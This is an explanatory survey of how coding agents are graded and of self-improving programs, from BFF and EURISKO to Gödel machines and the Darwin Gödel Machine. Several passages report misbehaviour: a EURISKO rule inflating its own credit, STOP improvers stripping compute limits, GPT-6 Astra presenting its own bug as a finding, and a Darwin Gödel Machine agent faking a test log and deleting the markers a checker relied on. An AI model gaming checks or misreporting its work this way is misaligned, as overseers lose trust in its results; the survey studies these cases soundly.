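The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes to merge into its code. METR (2026) reported how maintainers judged changes written by agents that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. After allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions, it estimated that they would reject roughly half. An agent that passes the tests on 60% of the tasks might therefore produce changes good enough to merge on only about 30%. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so METR does not treat the result as a basic limit on their ability.

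Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, turned this question into a benchmark. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, writing down what they would require of a change. Some criteria are blocking, so a change that fails one scores zero. Each task's author looks for loopholes by trying to pass with a deliberately wrong solution. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the expected one, to check that the criteria accept it.

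In one task, the agent must create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output was correct, so it would have passed a test. But the change failed the maintainer's criteria because, if someone later altered the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of a multi-line warning would go there.

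Maintainers write the criteria but don't grade each change. Tests and scripts check most of what a machine can check exactly, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. A high score is therefore a prediction that a maintainer would accept the change. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than in other leading benchmarks, but Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, which reviews a later version, gives the verdict "Not enough info".

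Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and more blocking criteria. It also puts more weight on requirements that an agent should be able to infer. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in another, the agent should fix both. The table shows how the stricter version affected some scores.

| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | Drop in percentage points |
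|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2. These scores differ from acceptance rates because a change that meets every blocking criterion can still lose points for style. The share of changes that meet all the blocking criteria is therefore at least as high as the score.

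Scores from tests alone can be far higher. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* uses hidden tests to judge agents on 65 changes from the software company's own code. The best agent solved 62 of the tasks at least once in three tries. Comparing this result with FrontierCode's exaggerates the effect of stricter grading, because the tasks differ and FrontierCode averages repeated tries instead of counting the best one. METR's result is better evidence because METR applied both standards to the same changes.

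Maintainers also make mistakes. In 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because a closer review found cases that the original missed. One of the merged changes contained a security hole.

### Grading by hand

Epoch AI gave language models work that its staff do and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

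Hong and colleagues still count a score of 65% as a failure, because a manager would have sent the work back. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented this as an important finding about those models. A test that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a report would have missed the error. The models Hong and colleagues evaluated did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that depend on judgment.

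In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that newer models also fell short of the employee standard on every task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Hand grading showed a large difference that did not show up in the benchmarks, at least on this one organization's work.

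Grading by experts is slow and expensive, and RAND lists bias and poor agreement with experts among the problems of using language models instead. In Epoch's November test, for example, the models preferred their own output to better work by people. Experts don't always agree with one another either. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, which covers a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts their agreement at only 71% on a sample of professional tasks.

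## Programs that change their own code

A self-modifying program, in the strict sense, changes its own instructions while it runs. It can do this because an ordinary computer stores both instructions and data as numbers in the same memory. If the program writes a new number over one of its instructions, the processor carries out the new instruction the next time it reaches that place in memory.

Programmers once used self-modifying code to save memory. In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Steunebrink, then a researcher at the Swiss AI lab IDSIA, explains that the practice mostly disappeared once memory became cheap, because such code is error-prone. Modern programming languages hide a program's internals to make its behavior more predictable.

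Ordinary BF keeps the program apart from the memory cells, so none of Becker's evolved programs could alter itself. However, the interpreter that Müller wrote for the language puts both in one array. The character `+` has code 43 and `,` has code 44, so a program that moves its pointer onto one of its own plus signs and adds 1 turns it into a comma. Akesson, in *Brainfuck*, uses this undocumented feature in a 19-character program that prints its own text:

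`+[-<+]-ÿ<<<<<<<[.>]`

The `ÿ` has code 255 and isn't an instruction. The pointer starts somewhere to the right of the program, and the first loop moves it left, adding 1 to each cell it reaches and then subtracting 1 unless the result is 0. This changes and then restores every instruction to the right of the `ÿ`. Adding 1 to 255 gives 0, so the loop ends at the `ÿ`. The next `-` restores that character, and seven moves to the left bring the pointer to the start of the program. The last loop prints everything from there to the first empty cell.

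### Random programs that start copying themselves

In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues at Google put random programs together and let them overwrite one another. They used BFF, a version of BF in which code and data share one tape. BFF has no input or output, but it has two heads that move along the tape. The instructions `<` and `>` move the first head, `{` and `}` move the second, and `.` and `,` copy a byte from one head to the other. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and the rest do nothing when executed.

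1. Fill 2¹⁷ = 131,072 programs with 64 random bytes each.
2. Pair the programs at random and join each pair into a tape of 128 bytes.
3. Run each tape until it hits an unmatched bracket or has read 2¹³ = 8,192 characters.
4. Cut the tape in half and put both halves back, whatever they now contain.
5. Change a few bytes at random, at a rate of 0.024%, and go back to step 2.

There is no fitness function, and the number of programs never changes. But a program can still spread by writing a copy of itself over its neighbor, and both copies can do the same in the next round.

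One self-copying program that appeared in the experiment begins with `[[{.>]-]` and ends with the same characters in reverse, `]-]>.{[[`, with filler in between. Both heads start at the first byte. The `{` moves the second head one place left, around to the far end of the joined tape. The `.` copies a byte there, the `>` moves the first head to the next byte, and the `]` repeats the loop. After 64 passes, the neighbor's half of the tape holds the whole program backward. Since the program reads the same in both directions, the copy works too.

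Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected takeovers by measuring how well a text compressor could shrink the whole collection. Random bytes barely compress, while thousands of copies of one program compress very well. The table shows how often self-copying programs took over in sets of 1,000 runs.

| Version of the experiment | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|
| Standard, 16,000 rounds | 40% |
| No mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings, 16,000 rounds | About 50% |
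| Standard, 128 rounds | 0.3% |
| One handwritten self-copier added at the start, 128 rounds | 22% |

The short runs test whether the random starting programs already included a self-copier. A single self-copier often fails to spread, because half the time it is the second program on the tape and its neighbor may destroy it. But if about 22% succeed, a takeover rate of 0.3% means that at most one or two in a hundred starting collections contained a self-copier. Mutation wasn't necessary for self-copiers to arise either. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that they arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other.

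Earlier experiments had usually started with a self-copier that a person had written. In Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray described in 1991, the first program was 80 instructions long and copied itself into free memory. Copying errors produced variants, including parasites of 45 instructions that had lost the copying code and ran a neighbor's instead. Avida, a later system, gives a program extra running time if it performs certain calculations, so unlike Tierra it has a fitness function. Tierra and Avida show how self-copying programs change once they exist, but not how the first one appears.

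### Where self-copying doesn't start

The choice of language matters a great deal. In a version of Forth, another simple language, a single instruction can copy itself to the neighboring program, and self-copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. Self-copiers also appeared on a simulated Z80, a real processor from the 1970s. The first ones wrote to their neighbors through the stack, and programs that used the processor's block-copy instructions later replaced them.

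SUBLEQ has only one instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result isn't positive. The shortest self-copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write in it takes 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language. When they added one of these to the collection of programs, it often took over. When they didn't add one, none appeared in billions of runs. The odds of getting 25 particular bytes by chance are 1 in 256²⁵, or about 1 in 10⁶⁰. Other self-copiers probably exist, but a random search would need an enormous number of them to find one.

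SUBLEQ is Turing complete, like BF, but this evidently doesn't make self-copiers easy to find. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) proves that a system can be Turing complete and still be unable to contain a self-copier. Its example is a row of cells on which many small machines can compute. Each machine marks the cells it has used, and stops for good if it meets another machine or reaches a cell another has marked. A single machine can still carry out any computation, but none can build a working copy of itself. Self-copying therefore depends on what programs can do to their surroundings as well as on what they can compute.

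### The re-examination of 2026

Compression detects self-copiers only after they have spread. Two years later, members of the same team built a detector for individual programs (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026, *BFF*). They ran each program next to random bytes, then ran the resulting copy next to new random bytes, and so on for five generations. They repeated this several times and counted the program as a self-copier if at least 48 of its 64 bytes were reliably preserved.

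They could now compare running BFF with testing randomly drawn programs. Minsky had wanted this comparison with chance for Friedberg's machine. Each BFF interaction changes two programs, so it counts as two tests.

| How the programs were produced | Average number tested to find the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Running BFF | 5 million |
| Drawing every byte value with equal probability | 29 million |
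| Drawing bytes as often as BFF writes them shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Making half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can place the heads exactly one program length apart, so each byte goes to the same position in the neighboring program. With this last mixture, random drawing needs about 53 times fewer tests than BFF. Knierim and colleagues report a factor of 25, apparently because they compared the 94,000 tests with BFF's 2.5 million interactions.

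Drawing a whole new program changes far more bytes than a BFF interaction does, so they also tried changing only one byte in a hundred at a time, close to the rate in BFF. The mixture with the value 64 then took about 990,000 tests, still only a fifth as many as BFF. Drawing all byte values equally often took 440 million tests.

The tuned mixtures contain some human knowledge about self-copiers, which BFF lacked. Without such hints, BFF was about six times better than drawing whole programs and nearly 90 times better than changing single bytes at a similar rate. But the very mild hint of making half the bytes instructions helped more than all the interaction between programs. A self-copier in BFF is also not very rare, since its odds of 1 in 29 million are almost as good as those of getting three particular bytes in three particular places.

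This removes the main reason to think interaction between programs is an especially powerful way to search. It doesn't contradict the finding that self-copiers appear without a fitness function or mutation, and self-copiers still need interaction to take over, because programs that never meet can't overwrite one another. Knierim and colleagues also canceled interactions that combined pieces of code from too many earlier copies. Self-copiers then didn't take over, but they still appeared, so they could arise without being built up from smaller copied parts.

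The exact numbers depend on the dialect. Knierim and colleagues mainly used a dialect in which copying a byte also moves the read head, so a copying loop needs fewer instructions. They report very similar results in other dialects.

### Evolving the rules of evolution

The aim of BFF is only to observe how its programs change. A designer who wants useful programs might instead let the search improve its own methods, such as the mutation rules that Becker had to rewrite by hand for "reddit".

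In his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that a learning system should treat every problem as at least two problems: solving it and improving the strategies for solving it. According to his history, *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (Schmidhuber, 2020), the thesis applied genetic programming to itself. Programs at the lowest level solve the task, programs one level up alter them, and programs above those alter the second level, with no fixed limit on the number of levels.

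Each level multiplies the computing time needed. Suppose one search runs 10,000 programs, and it takes 20 searches to tell whether a mutation rule is any good. Testing one rule then takes 200,000 runs, and trying 1,000 rules takes 200 million, or over three hours at the speed of Becker's system. Judging a single method for inventing mutation rules would mean repeating that whole search perhaps 20 times, which would take nearly three days. The thesis also describes a small language designed to reorganize itself, but according to its abstract, the results show no concrete case of self-reference and computers of the time were far too slow.

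Schmidhuber drew some of his ideas from EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat developed around 1980. EURISKO worked with rules of thumb, such as "examine extreme cases", and stored them in a form that other rules could read and change. Each rule had a worth score, which rose when the rule contributed to a valuable find.

One rule that EURISKO created soon reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat couldn't see why at first, but then discovered that whenever another rule made a valuable find, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. He found such tricks hard to prevent, because the rules could also change any safeguard he added to the code they had access to. In the end he put a small part of the program where the rules couldn't modify it.

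This rule scored well by tampering with the evaluator, as did the evolved program that deleted the files containing the correct output. Lenat solved this by preventing the system from changing part of the evaluator, which limits how much of itself such a system can improve.

EURISKO's best-known success was designing a fleet that won a national tournament of a space-battle game in 1981. Lenat regularly reviewed its results and discarded bad ideas, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit. Schmidhuber later called the program "human-assisted, non-autonomous".

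### Programs that build their own offspring

In Lee Spector's autoconstructive evolution, each program contains both an attempt at the task and the code that makes its children, so the two don't need separate levels. Selection for good solutions therefore also favors code that tends to produce good children. In *Evolution Evolves with Autoconstruction* (2016), Spector, McPhee and colleagues tested a version called AutoDoG, which uses the Push language and lexicase selection.

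To make a child, AutoDoG selects two parents and runs one of them with both genomes available as data. The parent can use instructions that copy a gene from one genome to another, delete a gene or replace one with a random gene. The genome it builds becomes the child. Some instructions return random numbers while the parent is building the child, but return fixed values when AutoDoG tests the program on the task.

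The easiest way for a program to produce a child is to copy itself exactly. If a fairly good program does this, its identical descendants soon fill the population and evolution stops. AutoDoG therefore has each new program produce several trial children. These must differ from one another and from the parent, and they must not all differ from the parent by the same amount. If the program fails this test, AutoDoG replaces it with a random program.

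Earlier autoconstructive systems had solved only easy problems, such as finding the formula 5x² + x − 2. AutoDoG solved a harder one, replacing the spaces in a text with line breaks and counting the other characters. It succeeded in 5% to 10% of runs, while the best earlier systems with mutation and crossover designed by people succeeded in about 50%, so its evolved ways of making children were clearly worse than the ordinary ones. Evolution still helped, because Spector and colleagues had never seen a randomly generated program solve this task.

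They also compared one successful run of each kind. In the ordinary run, children were always fewer than about 200 edits away from their parents. In the AutoDoG run, half of the children were fewer than 20 edits away, but some were almost 2,500 away, and groups of programs that behaved differently appeared and died out. This shows that the methods of making children changed, but one run can't show that they improved. The winning program descended from a random replacement that AutoDoG inserted in generation 91 after another program failed the test for varied children, so some of the success may have been luck.

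### The Gödel machine

A program that rewrites itself needs a way to tell whether a change is good. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and his colleagues used the success-story algorithm, which periodically calculates the average reward per second since each change and undoes changes that weren't followed by a higher average. If a program has averaged 1.5 points per second since its first change but only 1.2 since its second, the algorithm undoes the second. But a change can look good through luck, and a better one may have been available.

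In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The name comes from the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a mathematical statement can refer to itself.

A Gödel machine starts with two programs that run side by side, one that works on the task and one that searches for proofs. The proof searcher has axioms that describe the computer's hardware, all the starting code, the rewards, and whatever the designer knows about the environment. These axioms can describe the machine's own code without circularity because a program can contain a full description of itself, much as Akesson's program can print its own text.

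The axioms also define the utility function, which measures how good the machine's future is. A typical choice is the expected total of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life at time T:

u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)]

The search program looks for a rewrite together with a proof of the following statement about some moment t₁ in the near future:

u(make the rewrite at t₁) > u(keep searching at t₁)

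If the machine finds such a proof before t₁, it hands control to the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the search program. If t₁ has already passed, the machine ignores the proof.

### Why a proved rewrite is the best one available

A search that accepts every improvement can get stuck at a local maximum, as Becker's did with "reddit". Schmidhuber argues that a Gödel machine can't get stuck this way, because the right-hand side of the inequality already includes every rewrite the machine would find later if it kept searching.

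Suppose a machine has 1,000 hours left and earns 10 points an hour. Rewrite A would raise this to 12 but prevent further changes to its code, so the machine would earn 12,000 points. If it keeps searching instead, it will find rewrite B after 100 hours and earn 15 points an hour from then on. That gives 100 × 10 + 900 × 15 = 14,500 points, so the machine can't prove that A is better than continuing to search.

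Now suppose A leaves the search program intact, so that the machine still finds B after 100 hours. Making rewrite A first gives 100 × 12 + 900 × 15 = 14,700 points, and the inequality holds. A proof about one rewrite must account for all the later rewrites it allows or prevents, so Schmidhuber needs no separate levels for improving the improver.

The machine can sometimes prove which of these totals is larger without calculating either, for example when a quick change would make part of the search program run twice as fast for years.

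Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal only in the sense that making it is better than waiting for whatever this particular search program would find. A different search program or different axioms might lead to a much better machine. *Gödel Machines* also includes a looser version, which accepts a rewrite if it is at least as good as continuing to search.

### What the proof takes for granted

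The optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, since anything can be proved from axioms that contradict each other. The axioms must also be true for the result to hold in the real world. If they misdescribe the hardware or environment, the machine may construct a valid proof that a rewrite is useful when in reality it isn't.

The utility function also has to measure what its designer wants. A Gödel machine can't just replace it with one that gives easy rewards, because it must first prove that the replacement is better by the current function. But this requirement doesn't correct flaws in the original function. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular bits of input are both 1. If the machine could build a device that kept both bits at 1, it might prove that building the device was the best use of its time. Schmidhuber notes that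 if endlessly repeating one simple action brings the most reward, the machine may delete most of its software, including the search for proofs.

A Gödel machine must ignore any improvement that it can't prove useful. Gödel showed that any consistent, computable set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine also has limited time and memory. Schmidhuber replies that people can't prove these improvements useful either. But programmers rarely wait for a proof. They try a change, measure the result and undo the change if it was a mistake.

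### Why nobody has built a practical version

Schmidhuber's first search program divides its time among many short programs that write proofs. With K possible instructions, a program of n instructions gets about 1/Kⁿ of the time, so the search takes roughly Kⁿ times as long as running the right program alone. This factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the proof, so the method is theoretically optimal if constant factors are ignored.

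In practice, the constant is enormous, for the same reason that nobody can try every BF program. Even with only eight instructions, finding a proof-writing program of length 20 that runs for a thousand steps takes about 37,000 years at a billion steps per second. The machine could use its first proof to speed up its search, but only after finding it. Schmidhuber ends by asking which useful theorems a designer should add as axioms to avoid this delay.

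Steunebrink worked on an implementation and, in Muehlhauser's interview, described a system called Sleight, in which a program has about 50 million chances per second to inspect and change itself. He considered that part solved. The harder part was proving things about running code that includes the prover itself, because automated reasoning methods usually assume that what they reason about doesn't change. He also doubted that someone could start such a machine and just wait for results, and expected that people would have to test and correct self-improving systems as they grew.

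Automated proof has improved a great deal since then, as the proofs for 123 software libraries show. But a Gödel machine would have to prove that a change raises its expected reward over the rest of its life, and for most useful work nobody has axioms that describe users, other programs and future tasks well enough for such a proof. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a self-improvement scheme for language models is equivalent to the Gödel machine, but the guarantee still covers only changes with a certified proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent from 2025, tests its changes instead of proving that they help.

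### Trusting one's own proofs

Another difficulty would remain even with unlimited computing power. Suppose a Gödel machine is evaluating a new search program that is slightly better but uses the same axioms. The new version will later make its own rewrites whenever it proves them useful. The obvious way to show that those rewrites will be good is to argue that anything the new version proves is true. Since both versions use the same axioms, the machine would be proving that its own proofs can be trusted.

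A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that a machine that rewrites its own code can't prove in advance that every proof its successor might find will be right. It can still trust a proof it has already checked. The theorem shows that a consistent set of axioms that covers arithmetic can prove the statement "if these axioms prove P, then P is true" only when it can also prove P. For example, consistent axioms can't prove the false statement 0 = 1, so they also can't prove "if these axioms prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", which amounts to saying that they are consistent.

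LessWrong's *tiling agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle. A machine can get around it by giving its successor weaker axioms that its own axioms can prove reliable, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. Adding an axiom that says the old axioms are reliable doesn't help either, because the enlarged set can't prove its own reliability.

The obstacle doesn't contradict Schmidhuber's theorem, which covers only rewrites that the machine has proved useful. But it makes such proofs harder to find for the most interesting rewrites, those that change how the machine will evaluate later ones.

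The obstacle may also matter less if a machine doesn't insist on certainty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that it doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would preserve their way of making decisions when they change themselves, but Demski and colleagues sketch some first results of this kind for agents that choose whatever has the highest expected utility. Schmidhuber thought a probabilistic Gödel machine might be the most realistic version, since any physical computer sometimes makes errors.

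## Coding agents that rewrite their own scaffold

Current self-improving programs test their changes, whereas a Gödel machine would need a proof. They change the scaffold, the ordinary code around a language model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls it the harness. The scaffold writes the prompts, processes the model's answers, runs tools and keeps track of what has happened so far. Since a scaffold is a program, a coding agent that can fix other people's software can also edit its own scaffold.

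1. The agent attempts a set of coding tasks, and the system saves a log of each attempt.
2. A language model reads the log of a failure together with the scaffold's source code, and suggests an improvement.
3. The agent makes the change in a copy of its own code.
4. The system checks that the copy still works and tests it on coding tasks.
5. The system stores the new version with its score, picks a stored version and repeats the cycle.

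| Part | Example | Does it usually change? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | "Run the tests before you finish" | Yes |
| Tools | A command that replaces a passage in a file | Yes |
| Control code | A rule to try again after an empty answer | Yes |
| The model's weights | The numbers learned in training | No |
| Tests and scoring | The coding tasks and their hidden tests | No |
| Outer procedure | Choosing which version to edit next | No |

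Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, distinguish changes to an agent from changes to the program it is working on. By their definition, AlphaEvolve's search for better algorithms isn't self-improvement, because the improved code doesn't become part of AlphaEvolve. The change also has to last long enough for the agent to use it later, which can be within the same task. For example, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent as changing its own tools while it solves a problem.

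### An optimizer that optimizes itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with an "improver", a short program that takes some code and a way to score it, asks a language model for better versions and returns the best one. The improver is also code, so they ran it on itself. To score an improver I, they used it on a set of tasks and averaged the results:

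score(I) = average over tasks of u(I(u, s))

Here s is a task's starting solution and u is the function that scores solutions to that task. The first improver searches for a second improver with a higher average score, the second searches for a third, and so on.

In the main task, a program receives ten-bit strings, each labeled by whether a hidden selection of its bits contains an odd number of 1s. Some labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the labels of new strings. Over the rounds, average results on new instances of the task rose with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, so the loop helps only if the model is good enough at programming.

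GPT-4 wrote improvers that used known search methods, including genetic algorithms. One improver from this task also worked on five others. Its score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on a logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on assigning facilities to locations. Zelikman and colleagues don't consider this full recursive self-improvement, because the language model stays the same.

Zelikman and colleagues first put the limits on computation in the improver's prompt, where the improver could edit them. Later versions of the improver removed the limits, so the researchers moved them to the scoring function.

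### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

STOP worked on small algorithmic tasks. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, applied the idea to a full coding agent that can edit all of its Python code. In each round, the best version so far looks through the records of earlier versions, picks an improvement and makes it. "Best" depends on cost and speed as well as on success:

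U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

Cost and time affect U only up to their limits, and running out of time halves it. Under this formula, an agent that gave up immediately on every problem would score 0.5. Based on the published averages, the starting agent scored only about 0.6, slightly more than an agent that did nothing.

The agent didn't exploit this. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, its success rate on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to a peak of 53%. The rise was uneven, with rates of 47% in round 9, 27% in round 13 and 51% in round 15. Chance can easily move a score on 50 tasks by seven points, but the overall rise is too large to be explained by chance. At first the agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it. It soon wrote itself a tool for smaller edits, and later one that finds where a program defines a name.

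### Inside the Darwin Gödel Machine

Always editing the best version is a form of hill-climbing, so the search can get stuck. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps an archive of agents and can return to any that hasn't reached a perfect score.

**Choosing a parent.** An agent that solves a fraction a of its tasks and already has n working children gets the weight

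w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent's chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the sum of all agents' weights. The first factor in the weight is larger for agents with high scores, and the second is larger for agents that the search has used less.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance in an archive of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 17% |
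| B | 40% | 1 | 0.134 | 48% |
| C | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 35% |

B is the most likely parent, although C has the better score. Even A has a reasonable chance.

**Editing.** OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, then describes one general improvement, written as a request to a programmer. The parent edits its own code to carry out the request. In the main experiment, o1 also saw the hidden tests for the failed task, so it could have suggested code that contained the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no sign of this.

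**Checking and scoring.** New agents first attempt 10 tasks, and the system discards any that can no longer edit code. About half of the new agents passed this check in the run on SWE-bench. Those that pass attempt 50 more tasks, and the best few go on to a total of 200. As in AlphaEvolve, only promising candidates go through the more demanding tests.

Every working agent enters the archive, including those that score lower than their parents. Two versions in the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, but each had descendants that outscored its parent.

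The system can't change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. People also wrote the prompt that o1 follows for its diagnosis. Only the agent that carries out the edits improves from one generation to the next.

### Scores, controls and other models

The main run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced 80 new agents, took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified. It rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search from Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

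On all of Polyglot, however, the same agent improved only from 14.2% to 30.7%. The original agent scored almost the same on both sets, so the smaller set wasn't easier for it. About a third of the gain on the 50 tasks probably came from picking the agent that happened to do best on them.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
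|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive makes the largest difference, because without it all later edits build on any bad one. The search still achieved about three fifths of the full gain when the original agent made every edit, so much of the improvement doesn't depend on the editor getting better.

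Three full runs on Polyglot averaged a final score of 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so that result is repeatable. The comparisons on SWE-bench are less certain, since they appear to rest on one run per version. The full run cost more than twice as much as a run with a fixed editor or without an archive.

A scaffold can be paired with a different model without further evolution. The results differ sharply between the two benchmarks.

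| Benchmark | Model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

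On SWE-bench, the evolved scaffold helped every model, especially the newest one. On Polyglot, it added only about one point for the Claude models. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original scaffold gave 32.0%, more than the evolutionary search had achieved with o3-mini.

The tasks probably explain part of this. SWE-bench requires small changes to large existing programs, which is awkward for an agent whose editing tool can only overwrite whole files. Most Polyglot tasks involve writing one new file, so the starting scaffold didn't limit the Claude models much.

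### A checker the agent could switch off

Agents in these experiments sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as plain text without using the tool. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an agent that faked a log of passing tests, then treated the log as evidence that its code worked.

Zhang and colleagues gave the system the goal of stopping the model from making up tool results. The scaffold put special markers around real tool results, and a hidden function checked whether the model had imitated the markers in its own text. One line of agents reached 1.67 out of 2 with real improvements, such as removing made-up results. Another got a perfect score after two edits. Despite an instruction not to touch the markers, it had deleted the code that wrote them, so the model had none to imitate and the function found no imitations.

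The agent couldn't access the checking function, but the function relied on markers from code the agent could edit. Lenat had solved a similar problem in EURISKO by moving part of the program to where its rules couldn't change it. Hiding the function helped somewhat, since Zhang and colleagues saw more gaming when the agents could read it. They discovered the trick because the archive records every change.

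### Comparing several attempts

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each edit starts from one agent's failure on one task, which may have been an accident. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds of edit that use more of the stored logs. In one, the agent compares its attempts at two different tasks and looks for a common weakness. In the other, it compares its attempt at a task with an attempt at the same task by an agent from another branch of the archive. It tries to work out what the other agent did better and build that into its own scaffold, without copying the other agent's code.

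Suppose a failed task depends on five parts of the scaffold, one of which is faulty. An editor that picks one of the five at random finds the fault one time in five. If a second task failed for the same reason and shares only two of those parts, the chance rises to one in two. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this and confirm it in a simulation. But the proof and the simulation both assume that comparing the tasks is informative, and the advantage disappeared when they removed that assumption from the simulation.

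They also tested the method with the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They compared it with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, an earlier system that uses the same search procedure but bases each edit on a single failure. Each system got 200 task evaluations and 24 edits.

| Tasks | Start | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
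| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, after evolving on Polyglot | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, after evolving on Polyglot | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The difference between the systems on SWE-bench Verified is three tasks, which could easily be luck. The gap on Polyglot is much larger, but those tasks also guided the search. The last two rows are better evidence that the changes are useful in general, since neither benchmark was used to evolve the scaffold.

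Liu and colleagues tested the system with one kind of edit removed at a time. Without the comparison between branches, it scored 74.6% on Polyglot, less than the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which has neither new kind of edit. That lower score is more likely due to chance than to any harm from comparing two tasks by itself, since removing that comparison from the full system also lowered the score, to 79.7%. This suggests that differences of a few points in these experiments mean little. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent runs.

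### Improving without scores

Running every new agent on dozens of tasks accounts for much of the cost of these systems. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, November 2026) describes ELITE, a system that skips this step. In each generation, ELITE inspects the agent's code for weaknesses and proposes seven improvements. It builds each one separately from the same parent, compares the resulting programs and writes a single new version combining the compatible changes.

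In one case, the parent's tool for running commands hung on very long output and didn't report whether a command had failed. One of the seven versions added the failure code but still hung. Another could return 100,000 lines but left out the failure code. The combined version fixed both problems, whereas choosing the better of the two versions would have lost one of the fixes.

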